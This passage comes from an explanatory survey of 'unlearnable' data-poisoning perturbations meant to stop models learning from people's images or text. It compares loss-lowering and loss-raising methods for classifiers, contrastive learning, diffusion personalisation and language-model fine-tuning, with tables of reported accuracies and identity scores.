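The experiments favour the trainer in some ways, because the pictures were aligned and carefully labelled and only one person at a time perturbed them. They also involve face matching with pretrained networks, not classifiers trained from scratch. But the history of unlearnable data looks similar. Fu and colleagues' noise cannot help photographs that people had already protected with plain error-minimizing noise in 2021, and DUNE cannot help photographs that already carry either kind of noise.

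Adding a secret random element to each person's perturbations might prevent a trainer from using the public program to learn how to undo them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that designing such a method is an open problem, and it still wouldn't stop a trainer who waits. A trainer loses little by waiting when the data are faces, because a model that learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30.

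## What happens when some data is clean, or the trainer starts from a pretrained model?

Most of the results so far are for trainers who have no clean images, start from random parameters and train on the labels. Someone who scrapes photographs from the web usually has many that nobody perturbed. They can also download a network pretrained to recognise everyday objects, or train without labels. Each of these three things weakens most poisons a great deal.

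### Mixing perturbed and clean images

Huang and colleagues added sample-wise error-minimizing noise to part of CIFAR-10, left the rest clean and trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture. Fowl and colleagues did the same with adversarial poisoning. Both groups also trained a network on the clean part alone to measure what the perturbed images contributed.

| Share of images left clean | Error-minimizing: clean part alone | Error-minimizing: mixture | Adversarial poisoning: clean part alone | Adversarial poisoning: mixture |
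|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 84.30% | 86.85% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 40% | 89.77% | 91.90% | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 60% | 92.56% | 93.10% | – | – |
| 80% | 93.75% | 94.38% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

One clean image in ten was enough to raise accuracy with adversarial poisoning from 6.25% to 85.34%.

Whether a poison works depends on the poisoner's goal. A company trying to spoil a competitor's model needs training on the mixture to give lower accuracy than training on the clean part alone. Someone who only wants their own photographs to be useless needs the mixture to do no better than the clean part. The poisons come fairly close to this second goal. In Fowl and colleagues' experiment, training on only the clean 10% of the images gave 82.30% accuracy. Adding clean versions of the other 90% would have raised it to 94.56%, while adding the perturbed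 versions raised it by 3 points, about a quarter as much.

When 20% of the images were clean, the perturbed images also kept about a quarter of their value under error-minimizing noise, but only about a twentieth under adversarial poisoning. The two groups trained their networks differently, so this is weak evidence that loss-raising noise hides more of the images' value. On ImageNet, with half the images clean, adversarial poisoning actually lowered accuracy, from 62.79% to 61.20%.

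Poisoning works better when the poisoner controls every image of a class. When Huang and colleagues perturbed only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network failed to recognise clean birds but classified the other nine classes normally. In their face-recognition test, the network failed to name the 50 protected people but could still do face verification, that is, decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their features. Its verification was good, though somewhat worse for the protected people than for the others. It had learned to compare faces in general from the clean faces, and Huang and colleagues note that about 2,600 people are enough for that.

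### Why a shortcut loses its hold

Suppose 20% of the images in a ten-class dataset are clean and a network relies entirely on the noise. It classifies the perturbed 80% correctly and guesses on the rest, so its training accuracy is 82%. The loss on the clean images stays at about 2.3, the value for random guessing, so they keep producing large gradients. The network can lower that loss only by learning what the classes look like or by memorising the images. The perturbed images produce small gradients because the network already classifies them by their noise. The network therefore trains roughly as it would on the clean images alone.

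In the linear example from the comparison of the two strategies, shifting the empty features in every training item left about 60% accuracy on clean data. Suppose the poisoner shifts them in only 90% of the items, and the trainer fits the classifier by least squares, which takes into account how much the features vary within a class. Because a tenth of the items lack the shift, it creates a lot of variation within each class, so least squares gives it very little weight. Accuracy on clean data returns to 98.6%, compared with 98.7% for a classifier trained on clean data. If only 1% of the items were clean, accuracy would still return to 86%.

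Reversing the weak features, which corresponds to loss-raising noise, has a more lasting effect in this example. Accuracy is about 40% with 90% of the items reversed and 84% with half of them reversed, so the trainer would do much better to discard the reversed half. The reversed items contradict the clean ones, whereas a pure shortcut only adds something the clean ones lack. In the real results, adversarial poisoning also did slight harm in some mixtures, while error-minimizing noise never did. The harm is far smaller than in the example, probably because photographs contain much more information that small perturbations can't reverse, while the example has only one strong feature.

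### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to do harm even when much of the data is clean. They raise the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error rate, which they estimate from a finite set of images by letting every image vote on the label of every other:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{k\neq i}s(x_k,x_i)},\qquad \hat\beta=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_c \hat p(c\mid x_i).$$

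The function $s$ is large for similar images and small for different ones, and $[y_j=c]$ is 1 if image $j$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. An image adds almost nothing to the estimate $\hat\beta$ if its close neighbours all have the same label, because its largest vote share is then near 1, but it adds a lot if their labels are mixed. The poisoner moves the pixels in the direction that raises $\hat\beta$ and clips each change to 8/255, as in PGD. For photographs, the method measures similarity between ResNet-18 features.

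When some of the data is clean, the program holds the clean images fixed and perturbs the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the final estimate is never lower than the initial one.

A ResNet-18 trained on fully perturbed CIFAR-10 reached 28.12% accuracy with the new method, compared with 20.50% for error-minimizing noise in the same paper, so the new method was weaker in this setting. It was stronger when half of the images were clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, adding images with error-minimizing noise gave 92.51%, and adding images from the new method gave 69.68%. The advantage over error-minimizing noise was smaller in most other mixtures, and averaged only 8 points across all of them.

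The proof guarantees less than the word "provably" suggests. The estimated Bayes error for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, but the true Bayes error can't be close to 25%. The perturbations are almost invisible, so a person would label the pictures about as well as before, and the Bayes error is no higher than the error of any classifier, including a person. The estimate rose because the classes overlap more in the representation of one ResNet-18. Also, a high Bayes error on perturbed pictures doesn't limit a network's accuracy on clean ones.

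The case for the method therefore depends on the measured drop in accuracy, which is large but comes from the paper that introduced the method. A poison that lowers accuracy is also easier to notice than one that adds nothing, because a trainer with some clean test images can leave out a suspicious source, see the accuracy rise, and reach 91.16% by training on the rest.

### Starting from a pretrained network

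A network with random parameters starts with no detectors for ears, wheels or the noise. It learns to detect the noise in fewer steps because the noise is a simpler pattern. A pretrained network already has detectors for ears and wheels, learned from another dataset such as ImageNet. Training it further on new data, called fine-tuning, can lower the loss quickly by connecting those detectors to the new labels, which can reduce the noise's advantage.

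Li and colleagues tested this account on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. As they replaced more of its pretrained layers with random ones, training on perturbed data gave steadily lower accuracy on clean test images. When they trained on images with error-minimizing noise, the parameters of a randomly initialized network barely moved, while those of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean data. The pretrained network's test accuracy rose together with its training accuracy, so it was learning from the images themselves.

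Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, studied trainers who freeze a network's first layers and fine-tune the rest, a common way to save computation. The table combines the two papers' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures for training from scratch are from Wang and colleagues, except for synthetic separable noise, which they didn't test. The labels follow the May 2026 systematisation by Zhang and colleagues, who classify the kernel method and GUE as error-maximizing.

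| Perturbation | Recipe | From scratch | Pretrained, all layers trained | Pretrained, first layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | loss-lowering | 18.47% | 61.82% | 65.19% |
| Robust error-minimizing | loss-lowering | 17.25% | 74.46% | 50.42% |
| Kernel method | loss-raising | 11.83% | – | 66.77% |
| GUE | loss-raising | 13.62% | 23.17% | 55.29% |
| Autoregressive | designed | 13.91% | – | 64.05% |
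| Synthetic separable noise | designed | 13.54% | 54.20% | – |

Perturbations lose most of their effect when the trainer starts from a pretrained model. GUE seems to be an exception when the trainer fine-tunes the whole ResNet-18, but Li and colleagues got 71.42% accuracy against it with a pretrained ResNet-50 and 72.31% with a DenseNet-121. Pretrained vision transformers were even more resistant, and one kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against TUE, a transferable version of error-minimizing noise.

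Neither paper fine-tuned a network on adversarial poisoning. The closest result is the 76.56% that Hapuarachchi and Xiong measured for error-maximizing noise on a pretrained ResNet-50, where the noise did no better than the other poisons. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points less than one trained from scratch, so 61.82% is closer to full recovery than it looks.

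### A pattern that has to beat the picture

The poisoner could respond by using a pretrained crafting model too. Li and colleagues tried this with error-minimizing noise, and the trainer's accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%. This is probably because a pretrained crafting model soon classifies images correctly by their content, which leaves little loss for the noise to remove.

Their own method, BAIT, puts each pattern on the wrong pictures. It makes one perturbation per class. If $x^i$ is an image of class $i$ and $\delta^j$ is the pattern for a different class $j$, the objective is

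$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(F(x^i+\delta^j;\theta),y^j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(F(x^i+\delta^i;\theta),y^i\big).$$

BAIT's constraint describes an ordinary trainer, who fits dog photographs carrying the dog pattern to the label "dog". The poisoner then adds the truck pattern to a dog photograph and adjusts the pattern until the crafting model predicts "truck". Because the photograph still shows a dog, the pattern works only if it outweighs the image content. This lowers the loss for "truck" and raises it for "dog", so BAIT uses elements of both approaches.

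The program copies the crafting model, takes one training step on the copy, and updates the patterns using the result. It also makes the task harder in stages. The wrong label is first the one to which the model gives the highest probability, then a random one, and finally the one with the lowest probability. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with two and 14.40% with all three.

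Against the other ImageNet-pretrained networks, BAIT kept CIFAR-10 accuracy between 14.82% and 22.14%. It was weaker on CIFAR-100, where accuracy ranged from 20.77% to 28.02%, compared with 56% to 64% for clean data. The patterns also worked when the trainer's network was pretrained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and kept its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.58%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, patterns made on CIFAR-10 left accuracy at 24.22%, while five older methods left it between 37.72% and 59.44%.

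BAIT still depends on the poisoner perturbing all the training data. When Li and colleagues left 10% of the images clean, the pretrained network's accuracy rose from 14.40% to 71.88%, compared with 67.57% when it trained on the clean images alone. Error-minimizing noise protected the data less well. Accuracy reached 77.28%, so the perturbed images added almost ten points. They add only 2 or 3 points in networks trained from scratch, and the difference fits the idea that a pretrained network learns from the pictures under the noise.

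### Frozen layers, depth and architecture

Accuracy depends heavily on which layers the trainer freezes. Wang and colleagues froze the four layer groups of a ResNet-18 in pairs. With autoregressive noise, freezing the last two groups gave 12.41% accuracy, about the same as training from scratch, and freezing the first two gave 79.27%. With the kernel method, the figures were 14.57% and 67.12%. Li and colleagues also found that freezing early layers helps the trainer and freezing late layers doesn't.

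Wang and colleagues explain this by filtering in the pretrained early layers. They measured how much the perturbations change the features at each depth, relative to the features' size. In a network trained from scratch on perturbed images, the change grew from layer to layer. In a pretrained network with frozen early layers it stayed small, and the features of clean and perturbed images had a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two groups of layers (1 means the same direction). They attribute the filtering to frequency. Natural images have most of their energy in gradual changes of brightness and colour, and early layers trained on them respond mainly to those changes, while the perturbations are relatively stronger in fine detail.

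The frequency explanation suits autoregressive noise, which varies from pixel to pixel and which the frozen layers suppress most. It suits error-minimizing noise less well. Greyscale conversion and compression tests suggest that this noise is fairly smooth, yet the noise also fails when the first two groups are frozen, with accuracy reaching 64.93%. Frozen early layers can't learn to detect the noise, whatever its frequency, and that may be enough to explain both results.

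A poisoner can aim the noise at particular frozen layers. When the crafting model had exactly the same pretrained weights as the trainer's network and the poisoner also froze its first layers, accuracy fell to between 10% and 28%. With different weights, even another version of the ImageNet weights, accuracy was 45% or more. The noise had adapted to specific parameter values, which someone posting photographs can't know in advance.

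Wang and colleagues' own method, SSC, keeps the early layers of the crafting model close to those of a frozen reference network. At each update, it penalises differences between the two networks' Gram matrices, which record how strongly the channels of a layer vary together. The noise then has to lower the loss through early layers that still behave as they do on natural images. With the trainer's first layers frozen, accuracy was 32.96% on CIFAR-10, 24.39% on CIFAR-100 and 31.56% on TinyImageNet. These figures are the lowest in the comparison for ImageNet-pretrained networks, but still well above chance.

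The noise grows from layer to layer, which may also explain why small networks are hard to poison. Zhu and colleagues compared networks from a single linear layer up to a ResNet-18 and found that both recipes did more damage to deeper ones. A linear classifier trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images still reached over 30% accuracy. It works directly on the pixels, so a change of 8/255 isn't amplified first, while a deep network can amplify it at every layer.

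Architecture also matters at a given depth. Most poisoners craft their noise on a ResNet-18, and that noise tends to have less effect on VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutions without a ResNet's skip connections. Huang and colleagues measured 35.91% accuracy for a VGG-11 and 8.22% for a ResNet-18 with error-minimizing noise on SVHN. Fowl and colleagues measured 52.97% for a VGG-19 and between 34% and 43% for four other architectures with untargeted adversarial poisoning at half the usual budget. At the full budget the difference was less than five points, so a stronger perturbation largely makes up for the difference in architecture. The Bayes-error method is an exception, as its noise hurt a VGG-19 more than any other network tested.

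### Training without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images. It makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give the copies similar features and different pictures different ones. The trainer then freezes the network and fits a linear classifier on its features, which is the only step that uses labels. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, tested 16 poisons this way on CIFAR-10, using the contrastive method SimCLR. With clean data, the classifier's accuracy was 91.3%.

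Of the 13 poisons that other researchers had designed for ordinary training, ten left SimCLR with 86% to 91% accuracy. These include error-minimizing noise (89.0%), autoregressive noise (88.8%), one-pixel shortcuts (86.7%) and synthetic separable noise (90.6%). The other three lowered accuracy much further. They were class-targeted adversarial poisoning (48.4%), untargeted adversarial poisoning (41.5%) and a related poison that combines several saved versions of the crafting model (37.3%).

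Most poisons fail here, probably for two reasons. A pattern that means "dog" helps a network predict a label, but it doesn't help the network tell one dog photograph from another, which contrastive learning requires. Contrastive learning also alters images much more strongly than ordinary training does. It randomly crops and resizes them, shifts their colours and sometimes converts them to greyscale, and few designed patterns survive these changes.

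Adversarial poisoning probably does better because its faint features come from real classes, and a network that learns from photographs picks them up with or without labels. The kernel method and GUE are also in the loss-raising family, but gave only 86.9% and 88.8%. HYPO, which uses a fully trained crafting model but lowers its loss, gave 86.9%. An attack seems to need both a fully trained crafting model and a push towards the wrong class to do better.

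Wang and colleagues compared the networks' features for clean and perturbed images. Accuracy was lower when the features differed more, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 for their two measures of this difference. If the features are alike, a linear classifier fitted to perturbed images also works on clean ones.

#### Adapting each recipe

Earlier methods attacked contrastive learning by minimising its loss directly, which is slow. One took 48 hours for CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card, and two of its three versions barely affected ordinary supervised training, which still reached 94.5% accuracy. Wang and colleagues noticed that when they trained an ordinary classifier on labelled data with the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning, its contrastive loss fell too. They therefore kept the two standard recipes and only strengthened the augmentations.

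- Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) follow the error-minimizing recipe, but the program strongly alters each perturbed image both when it trains the crafting model and when it updates the noise.
- Augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP) follows the adversarial poisoning recipe, but the program trains the crafting model on strongly altered clean images and applies new random alterations at every step of the noise update.

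Each takes less than three hours. Wang and colleagues assume that the trainer tries ordinary training and four contrastive methods, then keeps the best network. The table shows the highest of the five accuracies. For adversarial poisoning and AAP, it uses the class-targeted versions.

| Dataset | Clean data | Adversarial poisoning | AUE | AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 43.3% |
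| CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 28.8% | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 53.5% | 34.7% | 11.7% | 28.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 66.2% | 50.1% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.8% | – | 7.5% | 24.8% |

The loss-raising version, AAP, is stronger on CIFAR-10, and the loss-lowering version, AUE, is stronger on the other four datasets, which have more classes and mostly larger images. On the ImageNet subset, AUE keeps test accuracy very low whichever training method the trainer chooses. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack, untargeted AAP, still leaves accuracy at 35.5%, more than three times chance.

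Each recipe also benefits from a different alteration. For the loss-lowering version, adding greyscale conversion alone lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 83.5% to 58.7%, while stronger cropping alone didn't help. For the loss-raising version, greyscale made almost no difference, while stronger cropping lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 44.9%. This matches the results for greyscale as a countermeasure. Including greyscale when crafting the loss-lowering noise forces it into patterns that don't depend on colour.

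## Do the two strategies carry over to image generators and language models?

Image generators, like contrastive networks, can train without class labels, so the poisoner has no label to attach a pattern to. Most current research concerns diffusion models, which trainers also use to purify images. During training, the program mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise:

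$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

The step $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The text prompt $c$ describes the image. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise. Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, a family of open models that work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network called the encoder produces.

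DreamBooth is a popular method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person. It fine-tunes the model on about four photographs with a prompt like "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that the model learns to associate with that person. A second loss term trains the model on generic pictures of people so that it doesn't lose the ability to draw anyone else. Training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card, and afterwards the user can ask for "sks person" in any scene. Someone who collects a stranger's photographs can use DreamBooth to make convincing fakes.

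The poisoner is in a better position with image generators than with image classifiers. Four photographs are easier to control than a whole training set, and trainers usually start from one of a few public models. Noise that targets particular pretrained weights had little effect on classifiers with other weights, but a poisoner can reasonably guess that the trainer of an image generator will use a version of Stable Diffusion.

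### Raising the denoising loss

*Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) starts from the familiar two-level problem of finding perturbations such that a model fine-tuned on the perturbed photographs has a high denoising loss on the clean ones. The simpler of its two approximations fine-tunes a crafting model on clean photographs of the person, freezes it, and uses PGD to raise the model's denoising loss on the photographs to be released.

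The other version, ASPL, repeats a cycle. It copies the crafting model, fine-tunes the copy on clean photographs, and perturbs the photographs to raise the copy's loss. It then trains the original crafting model on the perturbed photographs, so that this model comes to resemble the one a trainer would produce.

Le and colleagues used two measures in place of test accuracy, which doesn't apply to generated faces. One is the share of generated pictures in which a face detector finds no face. The other is an identity score, the similarity between a face-recognition network's features for the generated face and for real photographs of the person.

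On VGGFace2, a set of celebrity photographs, ASPL raised the share of generated pictures without a detectable face from 7% to 63% and lowered the identity score from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was smaller on CelebA-HQ, another celebrity set, where the share rose from 10% to 31% and the score fell from 0.68 to 0.50. The simpler version did slightly better there. Forty people also judged six pictures from each model, and on average they rated 4.72 as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it.

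Targeted noise pulls every photograph towards one chosen image. It barely worked, with identity scores of 0.57 and 0.58 on VGGFace2. Unlike class-targeted poisons for classifiers, it does not use a separate target for each label.

The protection weakens gradually as clean photographs replace perturbed ones. The identity score was 0.43 with one clean photograph among the four, 0.53 with two and 0.61 with three. A classifier recovered almost fully when a tenth of its images were clean, but that tenth was 5,000 images, a much better training set than one photograph of a face.

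Simple image processing does more damage to the protection. Le and colleagues write that it "slightly weakens" their defence, which understates the effect. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the identity score back to 0.56, and their strongest blur raised it to 0.59, close to the 0.63 without protection. The person was recognisable again, but the generated pictures still had many visible artefacts, some of which probably came from the blur and compression.

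#### Noise that survives compression

*MetaCloak* (2023) responds to this weakness by using meta-learning to optimise the noise across a collection of crafting models, and by applying random image transformations while computing the noise. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models*, tested it against ASPL with their own identity score, which runs from −1 to 1. JPEG compression raised the score from −0.67 to −0.21 for ASPL, but only from −0.35 to −0.34 for MetaCloak. But blurring raised MetaCloak's score to −0.07, above the −0.13 for a model trained on clean photographs.

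ASPL was therefore stronger when the trainer did nothing, and MetaCloak was stronger against compression but not against blurring. The test covered only four people, and the clean baseline was below zero, which suggests the scale is noisy, so small differences between these scores mean little.

#### Training a generator from scratch

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) protected a whole training set instead of one person's photographs in *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models*. Their method raises the loss, although the title recalls Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise. It alternates between training a diffusion model on the perturbed images and changing the perturbations to increase that model's denoising loss, as in the max-min version of loss-raising noise for classifiers.

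An enhanced version updates the perturbations using steps $t$ sampled with probability proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\cdot\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\bar\alpha_t}$. The first factor favors earlier steps, because the perturbation is multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and random noise drowns it out at later steps. The second factor favors steps that add more random noise, which Zhao and colleagues expected to matter more for image quality.

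They trained diffusion models from scratch on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of two and four times the usual 8/255. They then measured the FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better).

| Noise added to the training images | FID, budget 16/255 | FID, budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Random | 31.50 | 65.13 |
| AdvDM (raises the loss of a fixed model) | 34.01 | 79.91 |
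| Unlearnable diffusion perturbation | 56.52 | 106.71 |
| Enhanced version | 60.75 | 112.67 |

Random noise alone does about half as much damage as the enhanced version. A classifier can ignore such noise, but a generator has to reproduce its training images, noise included, so any noise makes its pictures worse. AdvDM does little more damage than random noise, which suggests that training the model along with the perturbations is worth the extra work.

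Protection also mostly affects the generator's images of the protected classes. When Zhao and colleagues perturbed only the first two classes at 16/255, the FID rose from 8.55 to 58.17 for those classes and from 4.27 to 7.81 for the other eight.

### Lowering the denoising loss

A poisoner can make images easier to denoise by reversing the sign of the gradient step. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents two versions of the same method, SDS(+), which raises the loss, and SDS(−), which lowers it. Both leave out the gradient through the denoising network, which halves the time and memory needed.

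Most of the tests concern editing, where someone gives a trained model a single protected picture and asks for a changed version. SDS(−) tends to blur the edited picture, while SDS(+) fills it with chaotic patterns. SDS(−) perturbations follow the edges in the photograph and look more natural. Human raters gave them 4.55 for naturalness, against 2.94 for AdvDM, although SDS(−) and SDS(+) score almost the same on standard measures of image difference. Raters also preferred SDS(−) for protection against editing.

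Editing involves no training, so a picture that resists it is an ordinary adversarial example, not unlearnable data. Xue and colleagues ran only one test that involved training. It used textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and learns a new word for the person or object. In that test, the loss-raising perturbations gave the strongest protection, and the loss-lowering perturbations received the lowest rating in the paper's summary.

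#### A comparison under one protocol

Myopia (2025) applies the loss-lowering strategy to photographs of faces. It keeps the noise at each point roughly below what a viewer would notice, and it optimises over random transformations to make the noise more robust. *Location Matters* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Myopia with Anti-DreamBooth and SDS(−) by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth on four photographs of each of 50 people per dataset. The table gives the identity score for two prompts, and a lower score is better for the protected person. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how different the protected photographs look from the originals.

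| Protection | VGGFace2, "a photo" | VGGFace2, "a dslr portrait" | CelebA-HQ, "a photo" | CelebA-HQ, "a dslr portrait" | Visible change, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.47 | – |
| Anti-DreamBooth (raises the loss) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| SDS(−) (lowers it) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Myopia (lowers it) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

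For the portrait prompt, both loss-lowering methods left the person slightly more recognisable than no protection did. Yang and colleagues tried four more prompts, and Anti-DreamBooth had the lowest identity score of the three methods in all 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. Their own method uses neither strategy, so they had no stake in which one did better.

SDS(−) changed the photographs more than Anti-DreamBooth did, so smaller changes can't explain its weakness. Myopia changed them about half as much, which might explain some of its weakness. Myopia also took the longest to compute, about ten minutes for four photographs, compared with seven for Anti-DreamBooth and just over one for SDS(−).

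The most likely reason for the difference is the model used to craft the noise. Error-minimizing noise for classifiers is crafted with a barely trained model, while protections against diffusion models usually use a pretrained generator that already denoises faces well. Lowering that generator's loss mostly makes a face look more like what the generator already predicts, which does little to prevent a model from learning the face.

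Glaze and Nightshade use a third approach, which moves an image's features towards those of a different target.

### Does the noise become a shortcut here too?

Fine-tuning is meant to teach an image generator to associate a rare word, such as "sks", with the face in the training photos. Liu and colleagues proposed that loss-raising noise works because the model associates the word with the noise instead, which is easier to learn than the face. That would make the noise a shortcut, with the rare word in place of the class label.

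They first checked how CLIP, which places images and text in a common space, represents the perturbed photographs. Clean portraits lie near phrases such as "a photo of a person's face". Perturbed portraits lay farther from such phrases, so they no longer matched their captions, and a classifier built from CLIP was more likely to label them "noise" than "person". Random noise of the same strength, by contrast, did not affect fine-tuning.

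In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues gave the noise its own phrase in the prompts. They added "with t@j noisy pattern" to the prompt for each perturbed photograph and "without t@j noisy pattern" to the prompts for the generic pictures of people. If the model had been attaching the noise to "sks" only because the prompts had no other word for it, this should let "sks" mean the face. They then generated pictures by asking for "sks person" without the pattern. They tried this method alone and together with restoring the photographs before training.

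| What the trainer does with perturbed photographs | Identity score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.271 | −0.425 |
| Gives the noise its own word | 0.160 | 0.038 |
| Restores the photographs | −0.215 | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.256 | 0.514 |

The separate word improved identity more than restoration did. Liu and colleagues also found that the images the model generated for "sks" after ordinary fine-tuning resembled those it generated for the noise word after the separation. This is the closest parallel to the classifier experiments, in which a network predicted the label of the image that the noise had come from.

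The evidence is weaker than for classifiers, though. The procedure also steers the generator away from the words "noisy, abstract, pattern, low quality" when it draws, which could improve the pictures regardless of what "sks" had come to mean. The choice of word also matters a great deal. "xjy image imperfection" gave an identity score of −0.131 and "bhi noisy perturbation" gave −0.494, worse than doing nothing. If the model only needed another word to associate with the noise, most rare words should have helped.

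Xue and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation for some of the damage, which is that the encoder is easier to disrupt than the denoising network. They found that a perturbation is about ten times larger, relative to the data, after the encoder has compressed the image. When they perturbed the compressed image directly, with a limit nearly ten times the usual one, the denoising network still predicted the noise reasonably well. Decoding the compressed version of a protected picture, without using the denoising network, gives an image distorted in much the same way as the edited pictures.

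DreamBooth normally leaves the encoder frozen, so a model fine-tuned on protected photographs trains on distorted, compressed versions of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the model must be learning an abstract noise concept, because its pictures look much worse than the faintly perturbed photographs. But the model may be learning the distorted versions quite faithfully, in which case the cause would be bad data rather than a shortcut. Both explanations could be true, and no experiment here distinguishes between them.

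Yang and colleagues' own method attacks only the encoder. It changes 5% of the pixel positions to make the encoder's output more uncertain, and it ignores the denoising loss. This lowered the identity score to 0.15 or less for the two prompts in the table. On Stable Diffusion XL, which has a retrained encoder, the score was 0.56, compared with 0.07 on the Stable Diffusion version the noise was made for. Light JPEG compression at quality 85 raised the score from 0.09 to 0.66, about the level without protection.

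### Words instead of pixels

Image perturbations rely on changing every colour value by an amount too small to notice. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so the poisoner has to swap, add or delete whole words or characters, and a careful reader can see every change. The optimisation is also harder. A gradient step on an image gives another image, but a gradient step on a word's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no word, so the poisoner has to search the vocabulary for a real word with a similar effect.

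Zhang and colleagues list three methods for text in their 2026 systematisation:

- A 2023 method, UT, carries the loss-lowering recipe over to word changes. Its tasks are classification, such as sorting news articles by topic, and answering questions about a passage.
- RegText (2025) plants patterns that go with the label in the training text, without using gradients. It targets the fine-tuning of large language models.
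- ExpShield (2026) inserts random tokens (words or pieces of words) into text that someone wants to keep a model from learning to generate.

ExpShield does not fit neatly into either strategy. Zhang and colleagues classify it as a shortcut because it needs no gradients, but it is designed to raise the model's error in predicting tokens. It also has no class labels to use, and they note that extending shortcuts to generative tasks is still difficult.

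RegText was tested by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, an open language model, for ten epochs on a collection of sentiment and toxicity tasks. For the last column, the model was trained on the other tasks in the protected collection but not the one being tested, to show how well a model does without that task's data.

| Task | Clean data | RegText data | Without this task's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.20% | 78.80% | 69.30% |
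| 2 | 99.20% | 87.60% | 88.00% |
| 3 | 93.89% | 76.08% | 66.07% |

RegText lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points, while the stronger image poisons lower a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 70. On task 2, training on the protected text gave no benefit, which is what someone protecting their data wants. On tasks 1 and 3, it still raised accuracy by about ten points, between a third and a half of the gain from clean text. Mistral 7B had also been pretrained on a great deal of text, and pretraining helps image classifiers resist shortcuts too.

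Loss-raising noise dominates in image generation, and it outperformed loss-lowering noise in the only comparison that tested both with the same DreamBooth training. For text, the survey lists one loss-lowering method and two designed shortcuts, but no loss-raising methods. Researchers have also applied loss-lowering noise to speech, music and video, where the survey again lists no loss-raising methods. None of the survey's experiments compares the two strategies on text, so the gap may reflect what researchers have tried more than what works.
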